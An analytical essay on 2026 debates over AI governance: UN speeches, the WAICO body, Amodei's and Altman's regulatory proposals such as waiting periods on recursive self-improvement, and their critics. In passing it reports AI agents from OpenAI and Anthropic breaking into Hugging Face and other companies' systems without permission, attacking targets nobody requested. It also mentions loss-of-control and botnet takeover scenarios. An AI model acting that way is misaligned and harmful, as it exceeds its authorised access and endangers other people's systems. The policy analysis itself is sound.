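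Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and warned that power might concentrate in too few hands. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes him as favouring a "middle path" between blind optimism and "doomerism". His main practical request was for agreed benchmarks to measure what models can do and how good the companies' safeguards are. An OpenAI executive had described this request to reporters the day before.

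Amodei, who spoke by video link, said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He asked for more than Altman did: a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification methods, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. He also voluntarily committed Anthropic to slowing down as much as safety required.

Both men asked governments to take part in decisions that their companies now make. But governments could adopt almost everything on the two lists without gaining the power to forbid a model, as with Burnham's guardrails. Verification might eventually lead to stronger controls, depending on who checked and what happened to a company that failed.

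Another speaker, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, called the dangers "real and imminent" and said that no member of the Council could contain them alone. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also spoke, and said his company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools were more restricted. Delangue, by contrast, wanted more open-source AI, which would leave any world body with far more developers and users to watch.

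Ed Miliband, Burnham's foreign secretary, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, opposed a global regulator and suggested that governments build their own expertise and share best practice. The United States can veto any substantive Security Council resolution, so the Council cannot create a global regulator while the United States opposes one.

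### Macron and the Pope

Two days later Macron received Pope Leo XIV at the Élysée and called for an international organisation for AI. According to an AFP report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he wanted to prevent the best models from ending up with a few people who would decide for all of humanity, and to keep progress in AI from leading to a loss of control. Burnham also fears a loss of control. The concern about a few people holding the best models would apply even if AI systems always obeyed, and it serves the interests of France, whose AI companies trail the American ones.

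Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a left-wing candidate in next year's presidential election, praised Macron for backing an institution to control AI in line with proposals from the Pope, China and some 20 other states. Macron, the Pope and these states agree less than Mélenchon's comment suggests, because WAICO, as its founders describe it, controls very little, and the Pope's remarks in Paris were about something else.

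Leo warned against "losing our humanity amid a paradise of machines" and named "education in ethical discernment" as the remedy, NDTV's *Pope Leo's "Paradise Of Machines" Warning As Concerns Grow Over AI Threats* reports. Later that day, at the headquarters of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, he said that new technologies must serve the human person. According to Sözcü's *Papa'dan yapay zeka çağrısı*, he complained that people credit computing systems with intelligence while discarding human beings they no longer consider productive.

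Fortune's *Pope Leo warns humanity risks losing itself in a ‘paradise of machines’* (2026) summarises his message as a plea that AI should not displace "or ultimately destroy" humanity. His quoted words suggest a slower loss, in which people let machines shape how they think and treat one another. Even a perfectly obedient AI system could cause this, and inspectors could do little about it, which may be why Leo spoke about schooling and conscience. He gives moral support to leaders who want AI to serve everyone, but his Paris speeches are poor evidence that he wants the organisation Macron described.

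### Inspectors or assessors

Advocates of a world body for AI usually want to model it on either the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which have very different powers.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept these inspections. The agency cannot punish anyone, but its board can report a violation to the Security Council. It also helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully, and WAICO most resembles this half of its work.

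Olivier Faure, the French Socialist leader and another presidential candidate, wants an IPCC for AI, where experts and heads of state would meet to review what the technology can do. The IPCC's scientists assess published research on climate change, and governments approve the summaries line by line. It has no inspectors, and governments negotiate over emissions separately, at the UN climate conferences. Faure would add a national agency to test AI systems before they go on sale. The UN already has the beginnings of an IPCC-style body for AI in Bengio's panel, which is supposed to report every year, while the IPCC's full assessments come every five to seven years, far too slowly for AI.

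An assessment panel is much easier to set up because no government has to admit inspectors. It can also settle some of the disagreement about how near the danger is. But if it concluded that a particular model was about to escape control, it could only publish the finding. The verification Amodei asks for is closer to what the IAEA does. Macron's organisation would be too, if he meant it to prevent a few people or companies from controlling powerful models, but he has not yet said what powers it would have.

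Modelling an AI body on the IAEA raises two problems. The first is that inspectors can weigh uranium, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Chips are probably the best physical equivalent, since frontier training needs enormous numbers of them. New American export rules, announced in the week of the Shenzhen summit, targeted smuggling and Chinese firms that rent computing power in third countries. The rules suggest that a government can trace chips to some extent, but that buyers work hard to avoid it. The second problem is that an inspectorate that tracked chips would depend on cooperation over goods that Washington is trying to keep from Beijing.

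The other problem is that the treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear states, which include the United States and China, to accept inspections. They accept them only on terms they choose. A similar exemption for AI would leave out the two countries where almost all frontier development takes place, and inspectors could not visit OpenAI, for example.

### Slow, blocked or captured?

More than 15 months passed between Li's proposal and the first ratification of WAICO. That is a long time given the pace of AI progress AISI has measured, but quick by diplomatic standards. Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and it was not established until July 1957. The time it takes to set up such bodies is a reason to start with something small, such as incident reporting.

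The veto is harder to get around. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which is how Bengio's panel was created, but the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states as the Security Council's can. WAICO cannot bind countries that stay outside it either, and no member of the G7 or the European Union was among its founders. Giving every nation a seat would let Kenya be heard, but no one would gain authority over a company in San Francisco unless the American government agreed. The United States and China could act faster by settling the matter between themselves in the dialogue they announced in September, but other countries would have no more say than they do now.

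China trails the United States at the frontier of AI, and shared technology, open models and fewer chip restrictions would help it catch up. It is reasonable to suspect that its proposal is self-interested, but the proposal may still be a good one. A government can want to catch up and also fear losing control of what it builds, as Narayan's remarks about Britain showed. The suspicion does justify asking China for commitments that require it to give something up, and WAICO so far contains few of them.

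Critics also worry that authoritarian governments will write the rules. Russia, Belarus, Iran and Myanmar are members, and SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will lead to the "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". But Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa joined too, and a body open to every state will include dictatorships. The Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA from the start, and inspections still became possible because both superpowers feared the spread of nuclear weapons.

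Staying out of WAICO also carries a risk. The Business Times argues that WAICO could shape the way much of the world uses AI without any formal authority, and countries that adopt its technical standards early may find them expensive to abandon. In October, China invited the European Commission to join, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. European governments could agree to join only if members allow outside inspection of their frontier companies, starting with China's. Beijing might well refuse, but it would then have to explain how it plans to keep AI under human control without outside inspection.

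## Founders who warn, keep building and ask for rules

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both men want Congress to pass binding rules and intend to keep building more capable models in the meantime.

David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, ridiculed this combination in June after two of Amodei's colleagues warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you," he wrote, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

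### Why someone who fears AI might build it

Sacks's summary is fair, but the position he mocked is consistent. A factory owner can support a law against dumping waste in the river while still dumping his own, because if he stopped alone, he would go out of business and the river would be almost as dirty. The same reasoning explains why a founder might ask for rules he does not yet follow, but not why someone worried about AI would start an AI company. Amodei has a separate argument for that.

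In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-made AI could also help defend against AI that others build carelessly. He concludes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

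If he is right about that, it matters a great deal who builds AI. Several companies can already train frontier models, so a cautious person who refuses to take part leaves the work to people who may be less cautious. Amodei also thinks a careful company can make its competitors more careful, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and the public can use its analyses of risk to demand more from all of them.

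Anthropic can also compete for staff. When a recruit chooses the company because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The embedded evaluators are the best public evidence for the Race to the Top. Altman matched Anthropic's commitment, and the White House accord that AI companies signed later in September recommended similar steps. OpenAI's conversion to binding rules fits the theory less well. The company attributed it to a recent jump in capabilities, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. The break-in may have done more to change minds at OpenAI than Anthropic's example.

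Amodei concedes that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can do more to improve its rivals' behaviour, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic has made the world safer therefore depends on how much it has improved its rivals' behaviour and how much it has sped them up, and nobody has measured either. Amodei argues that the company's record validates the strategy, because it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. These sacrifices are evidence that he means what he says, but much weaker evidence about the net effect, since a sincere company can still accelerate a dangerous race.

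Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his Substack, thezvi, regards the standard Anthropic is setting as "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the Race to the Top could lead every company to adopt Anthropic's precautions and still end in disaster, because those precautions don't work on a superintelligence. He also points out that Amodei admits a company can raise other companies' standards without being in first place. That weakens the argument for staying in the lead, because the extra influence may not justify the extra speed.

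Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping. He believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely. If every country agreed to stop together, only the first reason would disappear, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. Mowshowitz suspects that he would not.

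Amodei's position depends mostly on the belief that AI can be built safely, which is also the part he defends least. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. A promise to stop depends on the reliability of the tests that would trigger it, and AISI's directors could not vouch that today's safety techniques would work on much stronger models.

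### From disclosure to a power to forbid

Amodei's demands on governments have grown quickly. In June 2025, according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*, he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as "far too blunt", but asked for little more than a national rule requiring leading companies to disclose their safety policies. Anthropic later supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

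He asked for so little because he thought lawmakers who acted too early would probably regulate the wrong things. He later said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary policies. A fixed list of requirements could direct 95% of the compliance work to things that hardly mattered and miss some of the largest risks. Such mistakes are harder to correct in a federal law than in a company's own policy.

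In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI, including biological weapons, systems that act on their own, lasting unemployment and high-tech tyranny. By June he thought the evidence was strong enough to justify binding regulation. He was particularly struck by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, he wrote, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

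In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei based his proposal on American aviation regulation. Independent examiners would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The examiners could work for a government agency or for government-licensed private organisations. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

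Amodei wanted to confine this power to the four dangers and to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. As the head of a company, he has an obvious interest in such limits, but he also has reasons beyond Anthropic's business to distrust governments with AI. In the same essay, he warns that a government with an automated army or unlimited surveillance could entrench itself in power, and that AI may soon be too capable for either governments or companies to hold without checks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

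Three months later he wanted to slow the technology as well as test it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of models. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Little damage resulted, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. (Some reports, including Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, described the attack as part of a joint project between the two companies, which it was not.)

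His September plan had three steps:

- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

He said companies need government help with the second step because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while lawmakers catch up.

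In 2023 Amodei saw little point in a slowdown. The models of that time could not deceive people or act in the world in any coherent way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thinks "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

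This is a reasonable answer to people who ask what a slowdown would be for, but it is hard to reconcile with his estimate, reported by Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, that China's models are generally six to 12 months behind America's. A delay of a year or two would use up that lead unless China slowed down too or fell further behind.

### The five principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed a federal law, built on five principles, that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The largest change since June is that the law would cover models before release. Aviation regulators can wait until a manufacturer wants to carry passengers, because an aircraft in its hangar endangers nobody, but an AI model can do harm before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a law that applied only to released models would have come too late.

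The first principle, risk assessment, would require a company to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time it began training the model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. Mowshowitz supports this but thinks a company could easily game the reports. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's disclosure law and kept its own separate one, which suggests to him that a company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real".

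Second, government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models and audit the companies, and the government could block companies from training models or using them internally, as well as from releasing them. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" so that these decisions aren't secretive or arbitrary. Lifland (2026) belongs to the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might advance. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he doubts that any process could avoid contested judgments, because the science of assessing AI risk is still too weak. He would give the government the power anyway, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

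The third principle would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised to do. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators who work inside a company can check whether it follows the procedures it describes, while outside testers see only the finished model. According to Mowshowitz, the companies have not yet granted the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. If he is right, that is a good argument for requiring the access by law, so that a company could not narrow it whenever it became inconvenient.

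Amodei's fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by imposing a waiting period. The fifth, which he calls pacing the frontier, would block the training or use of models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. A regulator would need to define the thresholds, measure each model's capabilities, and decide how much improvement in safety is enough. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could check a cap by counting chips and hours, which is much easier than judging whether safeguards have improved enough, but a cap would slow careful and careless companies equally.

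Amodei wants a law because companies could break the promises they have already made. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed the White House accord but argued that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, his plan goes beyond the accord by making tests mandatory, covering models used internally and limiting recursive self-improvement.

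He also wants Congress to leave other protections in place. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him asking for a federal law that is "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Under his proposal, a company that obeyed the law would still be liable in court for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A company looking for light regulation would instead want a single national rulebook and immunity for anyone who followed it.

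### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would do

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The company could keep using its older models for research in the meantime, so a 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days.

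Suppose, for example, that research goes twice as fast with a new model as with the previous one, and that a company using the new model could build its successor in 120 days. During a 90-day wait, the researchers keep using the old model and do work that would have taken 45 days with the new one. They do the remaining 75 days' work after the wait and finish on day 165, so the rule delays them by 45 days.

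Now suppose the new model makes research ten times as fast, and the company could use it to build a successor in 12 days. If the researchers use the old model for the first 90 days, they complete work that would take nine days with the new one. The remaining work takes three more days with the new model, so the successor arrives on day 93 instead of day 12.

A waiting period thus sets a company back fairly little while each model is only somewhat better than the last, and a great deal if AI begins to improve itself in large leaps. That makes it a well-designed brake, since Amodei fears large leaps and small ones bring most of the ordinary benefits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, the non-profit that evaluates Anthropic, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Each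 new model presumably adds less speed than all AI help combined, so for now a 90-day wait would probably set a company back by less than 45 days per generation.

Lifland's group modelled the rule in more detail. Their median estimate is that if it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. They stress that both figures are very uncertain. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait, because he believes making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China.

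He also calls the assumption about incremental improvements generous. The wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might divide one large advance into several small ones and argue that none of them was significant. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as improving a future model. AI companies have used AI for years to write code that filters their training data, which Amodei considers mundane. The law would need a line somewhere between that and a model that designs its own successor.

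Anthropic is testing a voluntary version of the wait that Amodei wants in law. It lasts 14 days and exempts work on safety and security. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Häggström (2026) was scathing about this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. If there are six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, as he assumes, the 14-day waits would add up to at most 84 days. The legally required wait would be four to six times as long, but it would not satisfy Häggström either, because he wants AI companies to stop rather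 than slow down.

### Altman's limit on intelligence

Nine days before he spoke to the Security Council, Altman described the same two fears, loss of control and concentrated power, in a post covered in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI had resisted regulation for years, but on 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, he asked Congress to adopt mandatory testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting before it adjourned in December. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds that OpenAI wanted models to be required to pass evaluations before deployment.

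These requests are close to what Amodei had asked for in June. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against. It promised to support state laws until Congress acted. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further even after that, and the difference could matter a good deal if Congress passed a weak law.

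OpenAI wanted the rules to cover only the few companies building the most powerful models, and not to restrict open models. Exempting open models is hard to reconcile with its demand that rules depend on what a model can do. In AISI's hacking tests, open models are not far behind closed ones, so an exempt open model might give everyone the abilities of a restricted closed one within about half a year.

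On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for shared standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first, which is very similar to Amodei's fifth principle, is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The second goes in a different direction, calling for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", even for perfectly aligned AI.

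The argument for limiting an AI that does exactly what people want is that they may no longer be able to understand it. A president who accepts every recommendation from an adviser whose reasoning he can't follow still signs the orders, but he no longer makes the decisions. He would also be unlikely to notice if the adviser's aims changed. This argument adds to the debate because Amodei's principles are mostly about whether a model is safe enough. Such limits would also constrain OpenAI's products more than a safety test that the company expected to pass. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman admitted on X that this was not "a natural position" for him and that the details would "matter a lot" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

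OpenAI favours setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward perplexity a week earlier. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. According to the article, the main difference between the two plans is that Altman would leave the decisions to an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei would leave them to the law.

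That is true of the November essay, but OpenAI had not withdrawn its September request for binding rules. The company said then that voluntary standards should complement government oversight, not replace it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). It seems that Altman wants a law for testing and reporting but has not yet said whether he wants one for the limit on intelligence. Without a law, the limit would depend on rivals trusting one another, and OpenAI complains in the same essay that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

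### Hassabis and Musk

Demis Hassabis has asked for cooperation between countries more than for any particular American law. Semafor reported in mid-2025 that he had called for internationally agreed rules so that safeguards would apply across borders. Amodei would start with domestic law and a coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to everyone else. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented.

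Acting on that endorsement would slow Hassabis's own company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the day before Amodei proposed his waiting period, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. People were presumably still directing that work, so it was not the full recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to prevent, but a 60 to 90 day wait would slow down this kind of gain.

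Elon Musk, who now leads the AI company xAI, replied to the September essay, "Dario is right." Unlike in 2014 and 2023, he proposed no measures for governments or xAI to take. Outlook India notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Musk's reply shows that he agrees with Amodei's diagnosis, but not whether he would accept the waiting period, the evaluators or the power to block a model.

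### Would the rules protect the companies?

Critics close to the White House think that OpenAI and Anthropic are lobbying for rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. It is sensible to fear regulatory capture whenever a company asks for regulation, but much of what these founders propose is poorly suited to shielding their companies from competition. Both sets of proposals would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which spares start-ups. A waiting period would most hurt the company with the best model, because it couldn't use its advantage straight away. The critics' suspicion is more plausible when applied to companies about to reach the frontier. They would face licensed examiners, audits and resident evaluators without the staff that Anthropic and OpenAI already have to deal with them.

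Amodei's principles and Anthropic's profits overlap most clearly in trade policy, where the measures he supports would handicap the company's Chinese competitors. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists three bills he wants Congress to pass to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. He also wants to cut off China's remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one.

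Amodei argues that a longer American lead would give American companies room to slow down. The logic is sound, but it only works if they use the lead to slow down. Export controls alone would leave Anthropic and OpenAI as free to race each other as they are now, with less competition from abroad. Congress could address the suspicion by passing the controls and the domestic limits together, so that the companies could not be protected from foreign competition without also being restrained.

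## Those who hold that restraint is the greater danger

Dario Amodei would use an American lead over China to slow AI development. Donald Trump would rather keep the lead, and he fears that the country would lose it by regulating AI companies. Vice President J. D. Vance, David Sacks and several heads of technology companies also oppose most restraint. Some of them doubt that AI could ever escape human control. Others accept that it is dangerous but expect government rules to make matters worse.

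Opponents of restraint variously argue that it would let China take the lead, that it would deprive people of economic growth and cures, that rules would protect the largest companies, that earlier alarms proved false, and that regulators would themselves be a threat.

### Second place to China

American law does not bind Chinese companies. If Americans slow down and the Chinese do not, everyone still faces the dangers of advanced AI, and an authoritarian government has the most advanced systems. Trump made a simpler version of this argument in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. "We're looking at controls," he said, but he did not want to restrict American companies "where all of a sudden we come in second to China". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*, also quotes him as saying that China had "virtually no controls".

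Sacks made the same case against Amodei in August. He called a federal regulator "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He predicted that it would create a queue of models awaiting approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against a rival that "will not adopt the same constraints".

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, points out that China's laws on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. Those laws do little to slow frontier training, so Sacks may still be right that Beijing would not copy an American testing regime.

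But it is easy to exaggerate how much such a regime would slow American developers. Suppose every American model had to spend 30 days with government testers before release. Each model would reach the public a month late, but its developers could train the next one in the meantime, so the delays would not add up. If the American lead is six to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, it would shrink to between five and 11 months and then stay there. His proposed waiting period would cause a longer delay, because it slows research as well as release. Sacks's queues would become a serious problem if there were too few testers, which is a reason to hire more.

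A second reply to the China argument is that building superintelligence first may not benefit a country. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," according to a Fox News report cited in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* (Stan, 2026). That is plausible if the winner can control the technology, but if nobody can, the country that builds it first will be the first to lose control. The argument is therefore strong against rules that slow American companies without making their models safer, and much weaker against rules that make the winner more likely to keep control.

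### Growth and cures forgone

In November 2025 Trump wrote that investment in AI was helping to make the American economy the hottest in the world, and that "overregulation by the States" threatened this growth. Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) reported that he wanted a single federal standard to replace state rules. That is a more modest demand than having no rules, and a company that sells the same model in every state has good reason to prefer one set of rules.

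The argument from medicine is stronger, and anyone who wants to slow AI down needs to answer it. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If AI would eventually lead to a cure, and restraint delayed that cure by a year, roughly ten million people would die who could have been saved.

One answer is to compare the risks. With about eight billion people alive, a year's delay that lowered the probability of human extinction by one in 800 would save as many lives, on average, as the cure would have saved in that year. The dispute about cures therefore depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is and whether waiting would help. Someone who puts the risk at several per cent may think a well-used year could easily achieve that reduction. Someone who puts it near zero will think no delay could, and someone who expects China to use the year to overtake may think a delay would raise the risk.

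The calculation also assumes that AI will deliver the cure. Amodei, who believes it can, conceded in August that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". In November Sam Altman objected to the bargain itself. *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând*, Antena 3's Romanian version of an AFP report, reports that he called it a terrible sales pitch to offer people a cure for cancer in return for the life of a Labrador, pampered by machines but with no say over the future. Someone dying of cancer might accept that offer, but the decision would bind everyone, including people not yet born, and could not be reversed.

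### Rules that protect the largest companies

Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies. That October, Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. That is a fair answer to the charge of "fear-mongering" but not to that of "regulatory capture", because a sincerely proposed rule can still shut out competitors.

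Amodei gave a better answer in August, when he said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each must obey food safety rules. The comparison somewhat understates how much regulation could reduce competition in AI, since opening a restaurant costs far less than starting a frontier AI company, and losing one competitor matters more in a market with only a handful.

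The argument is strongest for open-weight models. In July 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, backed an industry letter urging policymakers not to restrict them. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to sign. Amodei denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he wanted mandatory safety tests for all capable models, open or closed. Although it would cover both, such a rule would probably burden open models more, because the developer of a closed model can add safeguards after a bad test and watch for misuse, while users of an open model can remove them.

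The letter's signatories argued that closed models concentrate risk. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they warned of "a small number of single points of failure" and argued that open models let many outsiders find and fix weaknesses. Sacks holds a political version of this view. He says Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

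Spreading AI widely is a sensible protection against domination, because many holders of a powerful tool can check one another, but a poor one against biological weapons, where one malicious user among millions might be enough. It also does less for equality than Sacks implies. Amodei points out that people still need a great deal of computing power to train and run open models. A government could reasonably leave most models open and restrict only those that fail tests for a few severe dangers, which is close to what Amodei says he wants.

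### Alarms that proved false

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would misuse it. Few would now call that model dangerous. By October 2025 Sacks thought the larger warnings about AI had also proved wrong. In Albergotti's description, Sacks saw a "goldilocks" situation in which AI had neither destroyed humanity nor replaced most workers, and a competitive market was producing gradual improvement.

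False alarms also do harm. The investor Gavin Baker argued on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts that Amodei's warnings had turned Americans against AI and added to local opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that people distrust the industry for other reasons, and that "a glitzy marketing campaign" would not fix that distrust.

Most of the warnings about loss of control were about systems far more capable than GPT-2 or anything available in 2025, so humanity's survival up to that point tells us little about whether those warnings are right. It is still reasonable to trust a forecaster less after each failed forecast.

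Sacks was also writing before the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other companies' systems without permission. The incidents did limited damage, and a later section discusses how much can be concluded from them, but they make it harder to claim that none of the worriers' predictions have come true.

### Regulators who need watching

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, equated AI with mathematics in 2023 and wrote that regulating it was "the foundation of a new totalitarianism". According to Fortune (2024), Amodei mocked the comparison to mathematics: "The whole universe is math."

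Andreessen's fear of the state deserves more respect. A government that decides who may use the most capable AI could reward its friends and punish its critics, or keep that AI for itself. Amodei shares some of this fear, so he wants to limit any power to block models to a few severe dangers. The best recent example of what both men fear comes from the Trump administration.

### The order against Anthropic

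On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for advanced AI, in which developers could give the government access to new models for testing up to 30 days before release. Some officials had wanted to make the testing mandatory. A source told Axios that Sacks, who had by then left the White House, secured both the voluntary scheme and the short testing period (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

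Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable was available to the general public. Mythos was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic had released it only to selected users. The restriction applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

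The government had not ordered a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

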